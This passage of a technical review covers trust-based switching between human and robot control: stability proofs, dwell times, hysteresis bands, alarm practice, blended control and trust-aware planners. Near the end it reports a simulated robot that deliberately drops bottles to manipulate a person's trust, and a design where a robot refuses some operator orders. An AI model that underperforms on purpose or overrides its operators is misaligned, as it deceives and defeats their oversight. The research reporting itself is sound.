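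Suppose the system uses mode 2 when x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and mode 1 when their signs differ. Starting from x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, mode 2 moves the state to x₁ = 3.0 and x₂ = 0 in 0.05 seconds. Mode 1 then moves it to x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −9.1. After one full turn, which takes 0.2 seconds, the state is 82 times as far from zero as at the start.

If the two modes swap places in this rule, one turn shrinks the state to less than 1% of its starting size. Both rules switch about 20 times a second, so the outcome depends on where the state is at each switch as well as on how often the switches happen.

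### Lyapunov functions

Engineers can prove stability without solving the equations if they find a *Lyapunov function*, an energy-like quantity V that is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and always falling as the system moves. In the example, V₁ = 10x₁² + x₂² works for mode 1 and V₂ = x₁² + 10x₂² for mode 2. Each falls by a factor of e² every second while its own mode is active.

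A *common Lyapunov function* is a single function that falls in every mode. If one exists, the system is stable under any switching, however fast. For example, if the software brings the search robot back toward its path at a rate of 0.5 per second and the operator does so at 0.3 per second, the squared distance from the path falls whoever is driving. The robot therefore converges to its path under any sequence of handovers.

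The two-matrix example can't have a common Lyapunov function, because one switching rule makes it diverge. But failing to find such a function doesn't prove that a system is unstable. Engineers usually look for quadratic functions, such as V₁ and V₂, because computers can search for them efficiently. Lin and Antsaklis (2009), in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, give a pair of modes that is stable under all switching but has no common quadratic Lyapunov function.

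Where no common Lyapunov function exists, each mode can have its own. Branicky proved that a system with these *multiple Lyapunov functions* is stable if, whenever it enters any mode, that mode's function is lower than it was when the system last left that mode. The function may rise while another mode is active. This version of the result doesn't prove that the state returns to zero.

### Switching slowly on average

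Branicky's condition requires a check at every switch. A designer who can't predict when switches will occur can limit how often they occur instead. Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, put the limit as follows. In any period of length t, the number of switches N must satisfy

N ≤ N₀ + t/τ_a

Here τ_a is the average dwell time, and N₀, the *chatter bound*, allows a few quick switches in a row. Now suppose that each mode's function falls at rate λ while the mode is active, and that at a switch the new mode's function is at most μ times the old one's. After N switches in time t, the value of the active function is at most

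V(0)·μᴺ·e^(−λt)

Replacing N by its limit gives

V(0)·μ^(N₀)·e^(−(λ − ln μ/τ_a)t)

This bound shrinks to zero if τ_a is greater than (ln μ)/λ. With μ = 4 and λ = 0.5 per second, the threshold is 1.386/0.5, or about 2.8 seconds. If the switches come every 4 seconds, each one can quadruple V, but V then falls to 14% of its value before the next, so it loses at least 46% per cycle. If they come every 2 seconds, V falls only to 37% between switches and could grow by up to 47% per cycle. The system may still be stable at that pace, because the calculation assumes the largest possible jump at every switch.

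In the two-matrix example, μ is 10 and λ is 2, so the bound is 1.15 seconds. The bound is almost exact here. If the first switch happens as the state crosses an axis and the others follow every 1.142 seconds, each of them also happens at a crossing, and the state grows by 0.9% from one switch to the next. If the average time between switches is above 1.15 seconds, the state shrinks.

The chatter bound affects how far the state may move from zero before returning, but not whether it returns. With μ = 4, three quick switches can raise V by a factor of 64. If the average dwell time is 4 seconds, the guaranteed rate of decline is only 0.15 per second, so undoing that increase could take 27 seconds. A robot in a corridor may hit the wall before then.

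One of the modes may also be unstable. An operator who steers through a delayed radio link can make the robot weave, and software with a blinded laser scanner can drift off its path. Liu, Della Rossa and Tanwani, in *Converse Lyapunov Theorem for Switched Nonlinear Systems with Constrained Switching Signals*, restate a condition that covers this case:

(1 + λ_u/λ_s)ρ + ln μ/(λ_s τ_a) < 1

Here λ_s is the rate at which V falls in the stable mode, λ_u is the rate at which it rises in the unstable one, and ρ is the largest share of the time, over a long period, that the system spends in the unstable mode. With ρ = 0 the condition reduces to τ_a > ln μ/λ_s. For μ = 4, λ_s = 0.5 and λ_u = 0.25 per second, it requires the following:

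| Share of time in the unstable mode | Average dwell time needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 s |
| 20% | 4.0 s |
| 40% | 6.9 s |
| 60% | 28 s |
| 67% or more | No dwell time is long enough |

A long wait between switches therefore does not ensure stability if the system spends most of its time in a mode that diverges. If the system locked into such a mode, it would stop switching and its errors would grow.

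A dwell time (the wait between switches) that guarantees stability as a fixed minimum may not guarantee it as an average, as a counterexample in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2025) shows. A designer who relaxes a minimum wait so that an operator can occasionally switch back sooner therefore has to prove stability again.

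Testing a system on regular schedules doesn't replace a proof either. Morris (2025), in *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability*, constructs a system with four state variables and four modes that returns to zero under every repeating schedule but isn't uniformly stable under arbitrary switching, meaning that no single rate of decay holds for all sequences. So a robot that copes with alternation every 15, 30 and 60 seconds could in principle do worse with an operator who changes modes irregularly. Morris's example is a mathematical construction, though, and gives little indication of how common the problem is.

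These calculations also assume that the driver knows immediately which mode is active, but the T-38 pilot kept flying as if the aircraft's stability system were still on. In *Stability of Feedback Switched Systems with State and Switching Delays*, Vu and Morgansen analyse a controller that receives both the state and the mode changes late. For linear modes, they prove stability if the delays stay below certain limits and the average dwell time is long enough. An operator who takes a few seconds to notice a handover is a comparable case, but nobody can give her delay the firm upper limit that the proof needs.

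### A driver and an automated car

*The design and analysis of steering interactions* (Kaustubh, 2014), a master's thesis at Delft, applies the average dwell time to a driver and an automated steering system that share a steering wheel. Control passes between them while the car changes lanes. The driver is a mathematical model that turns the wheel to reduce the sideways error predicted 15 metres ahead. The automation does the same for a point 50 metres ahead.

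Kaustubh found no common quadratic Lyapunov function for the two modes, so he gave each its own and calculated an average dwell time of 5.13 seconds. He set the automated mode's dwell time at 1.5 seconds, based on the minimum human reaction time. To keep the average at 5.13 seconds, each period in manual mode must last at least 2 × 5.13 − 1.5 = 8.76 seconds.

He preferred an average time between switches to a fixed minimum because a driver who panics shouldn't have to wait 5.13 seconds to take back the wheel. But he warned that an ill-trained driver who switched too often could make the car unstable. Switching that often would violate the proof's condition, which the car could enforce only by refusing a handover.

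The proof covers the car's position in the lane, its turning and its steering. It does not include trust, and it requires the sequence of modes to meet the dwell times. Two steps in the derivation also make the figure of 5.13 seconds less reliable. To compare the modes, Kaustubh had to give both the same twelve state variables, but the enlarged equations no longer met the theorem's requirement that every mode be stable. He fixed this by making the inactive controller's variables vanish almost at once, which amounts to assuming that a driver who hands over the wheel later takes it back with no trace of what they were doing before. The printed algorithm also searches for functions that decrease at any rate, however slow, whereas the dwell-time formula assumes a particular rate. If the program followed the printed algorithm, the true requirement could be longer.

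### Proofs for systems that include trust

The proof by Wang and colleagues concerns where robots end up in a system that can hand planning to a human operator. Several robots must visit a set of destinations without hitting obstacles or each other. The software divides the area into cells and avoids any that contain part of an obstacle, so it may reject a gap that a robot could fit through. When estimated trust in a robot is high enough, the robot may suggest that the operator guide it through such a gap by setting waypoints. Wang and colleagues assume that her consent depends on how her trust has changed and whether she is busy.

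Wang and colleagues give a formal proof that the robots reach every destination. Their algorithms ensure this by excluding *deadlock*, in which robots block each other permanently, and *livelock*, in which they keep acting without getting anywhere. Under autonomous planning, a robot also never enters a cell outside its plan, because a simple controller steers it from the centre of one cell to the centre of the next. Waypoints chosen by a person don't follow the cells, and they acknowledge that human planning is hard to verify.

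This guarantee has the advantage of not requiring trust to settle. But it doesn't limit how often the planner changes, so the robots may reach all their destinations after two changes or two hundred. It rules out livelock, an endless exchange of control that stops the robots from arriving, though it allows exchanges that merely annoy the operator. Wang and colleagues tested the system in simulations in which people gave live input with a gamepad and mouse.

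Williams and colleagues include trust in the system whose stability they analyse. Their framework connects five parts, including a commander, a group of robots, a channel for the commander's instructions and a channel for reports on the robots' progress. Both channels use event-triggered sampling, so the commander can attend to other work between messages. They claim *uniform global asymptotic stability* of a set of solutions, which means that the system approaches a certain set of states from any starting point, at a rate that doesn't depend on when it starts. This allows trust to keep varying, because a system can keep moving inside such a set.

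The events in this framework are messages between the commander and the robots, not handovers between manual and autonomous driving. One of its requirements, which an earlier sampling scheme already met, is that only finitely many messages can occur in a finite time. This rules out the mathematical extreme of chattering on the channels, but it still allows a commander to change her instructions more often than a person would find comfortable.

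*Trust-Based Variable Impedance Control and Passivity-Based Switched System Analysis* (Liao, 2023) covers trust and dwell times in separate parts. In the part on trust, a person and a robot arm carry an object together, and the robot adjusts its *impedance*, or how strongly it resists being pushed, according to estimated trust and the person's intentions. Liao compared this controller with other robot behaviours and found it better on efficiency, agreement and safety.

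The dwell-time conditions apply when the arm turns secondary tasks on or off. For example, an arm with more joints than it needs can keep its elbow clear of an obstacle without moving its hand. Switching such a task can add energy to the arm, so Liao uses *passivity*, the property that a system never gives out more energy than it has taken in and stored. This property matters when a person is holding the other end of the object. He proves that if the average dwell time for each kind of transition is long enough, the system is passive in a weak sense and its state stays within limits set by the disturbances acting on it. Both results concern physical motion, and the switches are between tasks within the robot.

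Saeidi and Wang's 2019 system, which switches between manual and autonomous modes based on the difference between trust and self-confidence, is closer to the search robot. Saeidi's other approach blends the operator's and the software's commands. Lin and Antsaklis report that linear modes with a shared resting point are stable under arbitrary switching exactly when they are stable under every blend, even if the proportions vary over time. For such modes, a proof that the robot returns to its path however they alternate would therefore also cover a blended version. The trust estimate would not need to be correct in either design, since the proof holds for any sequence or proportions the estimate might produce.

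If the program enforces the required average dwell time and each mode behaves as modelled, a poor estimate of trust can lead the program to give control to the wrong driver, but it can't make the robot's motion unstable. Proofs about trust itself need much more information, because the designer has to know how the operator's trust changes in each mode.

Adding trust to the state also makes the dwell time longer, because a quadratic Lyapunov function can decay at most twice as fast as the slowest part of the state. With μ = 4 and the fitted trust time constants of half a minute to eight minutes, the dwell time would rise from the 2.8 seconds calculated earlier to at least 21 seconds for operators whose trust changes fastest and 5.5 minutes for those whose trust changes slowest. A dwell time long enough for one operator may therefore be far too short for another.

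### A stable path with an unstable mode

A proof can also leave out the operator's problem, as with the robot whose distance from its path shrinks under both drivers. Even if the program chatters, the robot converges smoothly to its path while the joypad keeps cutting out. The mode isn't part of x, so no Lyapunov function of x can measure how often the mode changes.

Dwell-time bounds leave a similar gap. Kaustubh's average dwell time of 5.13 seconds allows about 700 changes of driver in an hour, nearly three times the fastest pace in Scallen and colleagues' experiment, which the pilots rated as more demanding than the slower ones. A stability bound depends on how quickly the vehicle's errors die out, so for a fast vehicle it can be far shorter than a person tolerates.

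The dwell-time theorems all assume that every mode has the same resting point, but the two modes of the trust model have different ones. In the cluttered offices, where p_A is 0.3 and p_M is 0.8, no average dwell time can make trust settle, and longer waits between switches make it swing further. If every spell had to last at least 10 minutes, trust would fall almost to 0.3 during each autonomous spell, instead of turning back at 0.4.

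Trust in this model is nevertheless stable in the sense that, for a given sequence of modes, the effect of its starting value fades. Suppose two operators start with trust of 0.4 and 0.6 and go through the same sequence. The gap between their trust levels shrinks in both modes, and after half an hour it is at most 0.01, even if the program chatters throughout. A proof of this convergence doesn't show whether the modes cycle. It also doesn't rule out lock-in, because operators who get stuck in different modes don't go through the same sequence.

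Proofs about the sequence of modes require counting the switches. This is easy with a hysteresis band if trust follows the model exactly. Trust always lies between 0 and 1, so it falls fastest when it drifts toward 0. With a band from 0.4 to 0.6 and τ_A = 2 minutes, trust needs at least 2 ln(0.6/0.4) minutes, or 49 seconds, to cross the band downward. It rises fastest when it drifts toward 1, and with τ_M = 10 minutes the upward crossing takes at least 4 minutes. These minimum times hold even if p_A and p_M change from room to room. They fail if a collision cuts trust instantly, or if the program acts on a noisy estimate that can cross the band in a single reading.

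Hespanha and Morse prove a limit on switching that survives noise. Their system has several candidate controllers for a process that the designer knows only roughly, and a supervisor that decides which one to use. Each candidate goes with a possible model of the process. The supervisor keeps a score for each model, which rises with its prediction errors while old errors fade at a rate set by λ, and it changes controller only when another model's score is lower by a set proportion *g*. This works like a hysteresis band, except that its width is relative. They show that the switching then has an average dwell time of

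ln(1 + g)/(2λm)

where *m* is the number of candidates. With two candidates, a margin of 50% and λ = 0.01 per second, the average is about 10 seconds. Earlier proofs for such supervisors had relied on switching eventually stopping, which noise usually prevents. In this one, noise of limited size increases the chatter bound, and so the bursts that may occur, but leaves the average unchanged.

The result doesn't transfer directly to a trust loop. The proved version assumes that one of the models matches the process exactly and that the candidate controllers stay the same while the supervisor compares them, but an operator gets tired, learns, and reacts to being replaced. The supervisor also makes every switch, whereas the operator of a mixed-initiative robot can switch modes too. In the Birmingham trials with a real robot, the program made less than a quarter of the mode changes, so a proven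 limit on its switching would not have covered most of them, though operators might have had to reverse fewer changes.

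## How wide should the switching band be, and how long the minimum dwell time?

The proofs about switched systems leave the designer of a trust-switching program to choose the width of the band and the minimum dwell time. Increasing either reduces the number of handovers but makes the program slower to act when the robot starts to fail.

The two-mode model shows how large this trade-off is. The earlier example of the cluttered offices has θ = 0.5, p_A = 0.3, p_M = 0.8, τ_A = 2 minutes and τ_M = 10 minutes. If the robot enters the offices from a long clear corridor, where the operator's trust has climbed to 0.9, her trust takes 2 ln(0.6/(0.2 − h)) minutes to fall to the lower edge of the band, where the program withdraws autonomy. The loop then cycles, with two handovers per cycle.

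| Half-width h | Length of a cycle | Handovers per hour | Time to withdraw autonomy from a trust of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.7 min | 69 | 2.4 min |
| 0.10 | 9.1 min | 13 | 3.6 min |
| 0.15 | 14.9 min | 8 | 5.0 min |
| 0.20 | No cycle | None | Never |

Even with no band, the program would take 2.2 minutes to make the withdrawal, because trust has to fall from 0.9 to 0.5. Widening the band from 0.02 to 0.10 removes 56 handovers an hour and delays the withdrawal by 1.2 minutes. Widening it further to 0.15 removes only five more and adds another 1.4 minutes of delay. Assuming one such late withdrawal an hour, the first step is worthwhile if a minute of delay does less harm than 48 handovers, and the second only if it does less harm than about four.

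The cycling turns into lock-in at a half-width of 0.2, where the lower edge of the band reaches p_A. As the half-width approaches 0.2, the only change in the program's log would be that handovers become less frequent, although at 0.19 the program already takes 8.2 minutes to withdraw autonomy.

All these figures are calculated, and no experiment has tested them with people. They also vary between operators. With time constants of half a minute to eight minutes, from *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, instead of 2 minutes, a half-width of 0.10 would lead to a withdrawal after 0.9 minutes for the fastest operators and 14 minutes for the slowest.

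### What a minimum dwell time adds

The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) describes the same trade-off for dwell times. If the time is too short, the system switches too often and may become unstable, and if it is too long, the system responds slowly. An advantage of hysteresis is that a large error crosses the band quickly, whereas a timer delays switching regardless of the error's size.

In the next table, there is no band and both modes have the same minimum dwell time. The last column covers the case where the operator's trust collapses as soon as the robot takes over, for example because the robot hits a wall.

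| Minimum dwell time | Length of a cycle | Robot's share of the driving | Wait before the program can withdraw autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 1.9 min | 27% | 30 s |
| 2 min | 5.5 min | 36% | 2 min |
| 5 min | 10.0 min | 50% | 5 min |

The timer prevents chattering, but it only slows cycling, because trust still crosses the threshold in both directions. Noise also still causes switches. If trust stays exactly at θ and the program gets one estimate a second, a 30-second timer reduces switching from once every 2 seconds to once every 31 seconds, on average.

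The timer also increases the robot's share of the driving, which was 23% without it, in a place where the robot drives badly. Trust falls quickly in autonomous mode and recovers slowly in manual mode, so using the same minimum dwell time in both modes lengthens the robot's short turns more than the operator's long ones.

Adding a timer to a band of half-width 0.10 does little in the noise-free model, because the robot's turns already last 2.2 minutes. A one-minute timer would block only switches that follow noise or a sudden loss of trust, and such a loss may be the best reason to switch.

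The average delay can understate this harm. Suppose the robot's turns last L minutes, the timer lasts D minutes, and a fault occurs at a random moment. The fault has a D/L chance of occurring while the timer is running, and the average remaining wait is then D/2, so the timer adds an average delay of D²/(2L) minutes. For 10-minute turns, a 2-minute timer adds only 12 seconds on average, but an unlucky operator waits the full 2 minutes. Faults may also be more common just after a handover, since the robot is often returning to the kind of place where it failed before.

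### Withdrawing at once and restoring late

The rule for withdrawing autonomy can differ from the rule for restoring it. Suppose the half-width is 0.02, the program can withdraw autonomy at any time, and the operator keeps control for at least 5 minutes after each withdrawal. In the offices, the cycle then lasts 6.1 minutes instead of 1.7, and the program still takes 2.4 minutes to withdraw autonomy when trust starts at 0.9. Raising the operator's minimum to 7.8 minutes gives the same cycle length as a half-width of 0.10, with which the program takes 3.6 minutes to withdraw autonomy from the same starting trust.

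Engineers who design alarms for chemical plants and refineries use similar rules. An on-delay raises the alarm only after a signal has stayed past its limit for a set time, while an off-delay keeps the alarm on for a set time after the signal has returned. Control Global's *How to reduce alarm chatter* advises care with on-delays because they also postpone real alarms. Dunn and Sands note in *How to Solve Common Problems with Industrial Alarm Systems* that an off-delay and a deadband, the alarm engineer's name for a hysteresis band, postpone only the return to normal. If withdrawing autonomy counts as raising the alarm, it is safer to delay giving control back to the robot than to delay taking it away.

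Robot software can use the same rule and still guarantee that the robot reaches its goal. *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023) considers a robot that switches from a controller based on learned data to a cautious one whenever the risk is too high, and switches back only after the risk has been acceptable for T seconds. The guarantee still holds because the delay only enlarges the set of situations in which the cautious controller acts. This is a mathematical result about the robot's motion and does not include an operator.

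Requiring the estimate to stay past the edge for several readings in a row filters noise well if the errors are independent. When trust is at the threshold, a run of n readings on the far side takes 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 readings to appear on average. With one reading a second, a 10-second requirement would let noise through about every 34 minutes. The real benefit would be smaller, because smoothed estimates and estimators such as OPTIMo produce errors that last for many readings.

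Unequal rules make lock-in to manual mode more likely. When the offices end, the operator may go on steering for minutes along a corridor that the robot could handle, and she loses the same time after a false withdrawal. Moving only one edge of a band also changes the share of time spent in each mode. Naghoosi (2011), in *Alarm Limits, Deadbands and Chattering*, simulated a noisy signal with an average of 2 and an alarm limit of 2, so the alarm was on half the time. When she added a 15% deadband, which lowered only the clearing limit, she had to raise the alarm limit to 2.16 to get back to half.

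Air traffic control has an example of the opposite asymmetry. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that can take over routine tasks as traffic and workload rise. It can leave tasks to the controller, ask for approval before acting, or act unless the controller vetoes it. The assistant steps up when a support score has been above one threshold for a set time, and steps down when the score has been below a lower threshold for at least as long. Taking help away from a busy controller too early is a risk here, and the assistant never handles the separation of aircraft. The longer delay therefore belongs on whichever switch would do more harm if made by mistake.

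### Overrides that ignore the timer

Some changes can't wait for the minimum dwell time to pass. The operator's button should always work, as it did on the Birmingham robot, and a robot about to hit something should stop regardless of its trust estimate or timer. Stopping is often safer than an immediate handover, because it gives the operator time to see what has gone wrong before she has to steer.

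Veyrié and colleagues' assistant has a different kind of override. It leaves its most active mode without waiting if its estimate of the controller's mental state becomes unreliable, and it can't return until the estimate is good enough. A trust-switching program could likewise stop using its trust estimate to grant autonomy when that estimate is unreliable.

Overrides can also cause cycling. Under Veyrié and colleagues' published rules, heavy traffic alone can move the assistant from manual to the middle mode even when the mental-state estimate is unreliable, but the assistant leaves the middle mode if the estimate "becomes" unreliable. If the software applies this second rule whenever the estimate is unreliable, a long spell of heavy traffic with a poor estimate would move the assistant up and down repeatedly, at a pace set by its waiting times. If the rule applies only at the moment the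 estimate becomes unreliable, there is no cycle. Before restoring a mode, the software should also check that the reason for the override has gone.

### Bands that change

The switching band can widen when the estimate is noisy and narrow when it is clear. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that a band whose width depends on the system's state still enforces a minimum dwell time, as long as the width never falls below a fixed limit. Varying the width above that limit can reduce needless switching.

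Widening the band as noise increases can stop the program from withdrawing autonomy from a failing robot. Suppose the half-width is always twice the standard deviation σ of the noise, so that it is 0.10 at σ = 0.05. If dust on the search robot's sensors doubles the noise in the estimate, the half-width becomes 0.20, at which autonomy is never withdrawn in the offices. One way to avoid this is to let noise raise only the upper edge, so that a noisier estimate makes autonomy harder to gain without making it harder to withdraw.

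The designer can also set a switching cost and let it determine the band, rather than choosing a width directly. In Banik and Hovakimyan's model, the robot keeps control until the extra expected cost of letting it continue exceeds the switching cost divided by the operator's probability of overriding. When the operator is in control, a handover requires both sides to agree. The conditions for switching therefore differ by direction, and the gap between them changes with the operator's behaviour.

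### Published settings

None of the published trust-switching programs described here has a tested switching band or dwell time. Other fields offer figures, but most are not backed by an experiment that compares alternatives.

| System | Setting | Reason or evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Plant alarms on flow and pressure | Deadband of 5% (flow) or 2% (pressure), delay of 15 s | Recommendations from industry standards, which Naghoosi lists |
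| Plant alarms on level and temperature | Deadband of 5% (level) or 1% (temperature), delay of 60 s | The same standards |
| Shared steering of a car | 1.5 s minimum in automated mode, 5.13 s on average | Human reaction time, and Kaustubh's stability calculation |
| Shared control that blends human and machine commands | 0.08 s filter on the machine's share | Slightly faster than a human reflex |
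| Air traffic control assistant | 5 s to veto an action | Controllers in a workshop asked for 10 to 15 s |
| Simulated supervision of unmanned vehicles | Automation stays on for 1 to 30 s | Little further gain after about 10 s |

Dunn and Sands report from professional experience, without data, that a deadband of 1% or an off-delay of 5 seconds greatly reduces chattering, and that an off-delay of 60 seconds turns a cluster of alarms into one. ISA (2024), a technical report from the International Society of Automation on choosing deadbands and delays, warns that following its guidance will not necessarily prevent alarm problems. Naghoosi argues that signals differ too much in structure and noise for one rule to suit them all. On a trust scale from 0 to 1, a 5% deadband would have a half-width of 0.025, which covers two standard deviations of noise only if σ is below about 0.01.

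The filter in *Uncertainty-based Arbitration of Human-Machine Shared Control* (2015) has the clearest justification. The machine's share of control depends on how certain it is, and the filter smooths that share with a time constant of 0.08 seconds, just below the 0.1 seconds of the human neuromuscular reflex. When the researchers switched the filter on during an experiment, the chattering diminished. This time constant suits a person holding a control that pushes back, but it is far too short for trust that changes over minutes.

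The controllers' request for a longer veto period came from a workshop where two experts reviewed a prototype and gave their opinions. They also wanted to see mode changes five or six minutes ahead, because they plan that far ahead. Veyrié and colleagues specify hysteresis and dwell times in their design but publish no values for them and make no claim about performance.

Rusnock (2013), in *Simulation-based Cognitive Workload Modeling and Evaluation of Adaptive Automation*, compared settings most directly, although the trigger was workload and the operators were simulated. Each simulated operator looked for threats and for changes on a map, and automation took over part of the work when predicted workload reached 24 on the model's scale. Rusnock checked the task model against data from real people, but tested the adaptive automation only in simulation.

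In one simulation experiment, the automation stayed on for at least 1, 2, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 seconds. Longer minimum periods lowered both workload and the operator's awareness of the situation, with most of the change occurring as the minimum rose to 10 seconds. In another, the automation switched off when workload fell below a threshold between 5 and 24, which in effect varied the width of the band. Rusnock concluded that fixed periods were better for reducing workload and switch-off thresholds for preserving awareness, so the best setting depended on the designer's goal.

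The switch-on threshold often made little difference. Any value from 10 to 24 gave nearly the same workload, and so did any from 25 to 40, but in one condition the workload jumped from 11.7 at a threshold of 24 to 13.7 at 25, compared with 14.3 without automation. The simulated workload probably moved between a few fixed levels, so changing the threshold mattered only when it crossed one of those levels. Designers who test only two or three settings could miss such a step or mistake it for a smooth trend.

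*Evaluation of a Decision Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support* (2022) argues for testing several thresholds with air traffic controllers, because the threshold largely determines how often the system adapts and designers otherwise risk setting it arbitrarily. The same applies to a trust threshold.

### Setting both values

The following procedure combines the calculations with measurements that a designer can make. The figures continue the cluttered-office example. Nobody has tested the procedure as a whole.

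1. Measure the noise. Let an operator watch the robot do one unchanging task, and record how much the trust estimate scatters over several minutes. Compare its average with her ratings too, because no band corrects an estimate that is always too high or too low. Suppose σ is 0.04, with one estimate a second.

2. Measure how trust changes. Use ratings from several operators to find p_A and τ_A where the robot drives badly, and p_M and τ_M while they steer with the display that they will really have. Fit good and bad performance separately, since people may respond to them at different rates.

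3. Decide how late a withdrawal may be, and calculate the lower edge from it. If t is the longest acceptable time and T₀ the starting trust, the edge is p_A + (T₀ − p_A)e^(−t/τ_A). For 3 minutes and a starting trust of 0.9, this gives 0.43. Use the slowest operator's τ_A if the program can't adapt to individuals. If 3 minutes is too long for a particular failure, give that failure an override, because no band can make trust fall faster.

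4. Set the upper edge from the noise. A half-width of 3σ lets independent noise change the mode about once every 12 minutes in the worst case, when trust sits in the middle of the band. The full band is then 6σ wide, or 0.24, so the upper edge is 0.67. The threshold θ becomes 0.55 and h becomes 0.12, and the model predicts a cycle of about 12 and a half minutes. The upper edge has to stay well below p_M, or the operator will never regain enough trust to return control. If it doesn't, the designer has to reduce the noise, improve the display or accept later withdrawals.

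5. Choose a dwell time for each direction. After the operator takes over, the timer should outlast the manoeuvres for which people usually take over, and timing those manoeuvres requires tests with people. Birmingham's couple of seconds was too short for an operator inspecting a sign. After the robot takes over, the timer should be short or absent, and overrides should ignore both.

6. Compare several settings with real operators. The table of handovers and withdrawal times shows which settings are worth trying, but only people can show how much a handover costs them. Alarm engineers often count an alarm as chattering if it sounds twice within 60 seconds, according to Dunn and Sands, and a designer could count handovers that either side reverses within a similar time. The sessions also have to be long enough. Lagu, in *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, monitored the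 level of automation in a system that reallocated tasks according to performance or heart rate, and found no strong evidence that it settled within 30 minutes. With a cycle of twelve and a half minutes, a half-hour session would contain barely two.

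## What can replace a simple threshold switch?

Bands and timers make a threshold switch flip less often, but the program still hands over the whole task at once when one number crosses the threshold. Designers have also tried dividing control continuously, planning ahead with a model of trust, asking the operator before a handover, and inferring the operator's goal. Each approach removes some causes of switching but can still oscillate or get stuck.

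### Sharing control continuously

A robot that blends commands follows a weighted average of the operator's and the software's:

u = (1 − s)·u_H + s·u_R

Here u_H is the joypad command, u_R is the software's command, and s is the software's share. Saeidi, Wagner and Wang (2017), in *A Mixed-Initiative Haptic Teleoperation Strategy for Mobile Robotic Systems*, scale the two commands by a function of computed trust. *Mutual trust based human-machine shared steering control of intelligent vehicles* (2025) applies the idea to a car whose driver and automatic controller share the steering.

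Li, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling Conflicting Intents*, compared continuous adjustment with a two-mode switch. Their controller uses a Kalman filter to track the operator's trust in the robot and the robot's computed trust in the operator. It adjusts the degree of automation by *receding-horizon optimisation*, in which it calculates the best commands for a short period ahead, carries out the first one, and recalculates. Twenty people steered a partly autonomous robot with both methods. Compared with switching, the continuous controller reduced their workload by 14.3% and improved usability by 9.9%.

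Without modes, the system cannot chatter, and trust can swing slowly only if there is a delay, as the earlier formula for the critical delay showed. But the operator and the software can still steer toward different goals. Suppose the operator of the search robot wants to move left at 0.1 metres per second to read a hazard sign, while the software, with a 0.7 share of control, steers right at 0.2 toward the old goal. She has to command 0.8 to the left, eight times the speed she wants. If the trust estimate then drops and the software's share falls to 0.3, the same joypad position sends the robot left at 0.5. She pulls back sharply, so the conflict appears in her commands instead of as mode changes, and she also feels it in her hand if the joypad pushes back.

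The change in share can cause an oscillation even if the operator and the software want the same thing. Her share of control has risen from 30% to 70%, so each joypad movement has 2.3 times its former effect. If she was correcting errors at a crossover frequency of 1 radian per second, she is now correcting them at 2.3 until she adapts. The limit is about 2 for a robot with half a second of radio delay, so the robot starts to weave. This calculation leaves out the software's own steering, which might damp the weaving. Limiting how fast the share can change would give her time to adapt, much as a dwell time does for a switch.

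Workload and usability scores would reveal such a struggle only if it tired or annoyed people. To find out whether blending removes oscillation or only moves it, an experimenter would have to record the joypad commands and any forces, and look for reversals in both.

*Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling* shares control by defining a robot's autonomy as the probability that it will refuse an instruction that conflicts with its own reasoning. In its example, a responder orders a robot to a building while the robot has detected a gas leak elsewhere. At an autonomy of 0.6, the robot refuses six such orders in ten. If it decides afresh each time she repeats the order, she will need 2.5 attempts on average. The robot also infers her trust from these messages, so the repeated orders could distort its estimate.

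### Planning ahead with a model of trust

A planner can consider how its next action will change trust, while a threshold switch only reacts to the current trust estimate. Most such planners use a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a model for choosing the series of actions that should earn the most reward over time when part of the situation, here the person's trust, can only be inferred.

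*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) presents a "trust-POMDP" for a robot arm that clears three water bottles, a fish can and a wine glass off a table. Each time the arm reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or pick up the object instead. The last column below follows from the points for each outcome.

| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot drops it | Person picks it up | Chance of success above which letting the robot try pays |
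|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 | Any |
| Can | 2 | −4 | 0 | 67% |
| Glass | 3 | −9 | 0 | 75% |

A robot that ignored trust began with the glass, which was worth the most, and distrustful people stopped it. The trust-POMDP robot moved the bottles first and left the glass until trust had grown. In an online experiment with 201 people, participants intervened 31% less often on the glass and 54% less often on the can with the trust-POMDP robot than with the robot that ignored trust. With a real arm and 20 people, interventions fell by 71% on the glass and to zero on the can.

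In these experiments the robot never failed, so every intervention was a mistake and anything that discouraged people from intervening improved the score. Average trust ratings also changed in much the same way with both robots. Chen and colleagues suggest that early successes with the riskier objects raised trust more, which offset the extra interventions. Their model of people's choices fitted only slightly better than one that left out trust (log-likelihoods of −153.4 and −156.4), although it had more adjustable parameters.

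They then simulated a robot that drops the glass nine times in ten. The robot first reaches for the can to see whether the person stops it. If the person lets it continue, the robot infers that trust is high and drops the bottles on purpose, so that the person will take over the glass. The robot would lose 7.8 points on average by attempting the glass, but it gives up at most 0.9 points by dropping all three bottles, because Chen and colleagues had cut the reward for a bottle to 0.3. Dropping the bottles is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance that the person leaves the glass to the robot by at least about 12 percentage points. At the original reward of 1 per bottle, it would have to lower that chance by about 38 points.

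A planner can also change what people see instead of what the robot does. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) had people search simulated buildings for gunmen with advice from a robot that was right 70% of the time. The simplest display gave the robot's finding and recommended light or heavy armour. The second added a sensor reading, and the third also added seven thermal images. A POMDP fitted to data from 196 people estimated trust from whether they followed the advice and workload from how long they took to decide, then chose a display for each building.

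In two tests, with 100 and 97 people, always showing the fullest display gave the best decisions, but people took longer to decide. The controller's results fell between those of the fullest and plainest displays, and designers could usefully move them either way by changing the weight given to speed. But alternating between the displays at random might also give results in between, and the comparison with fixed displays can't rule this out.

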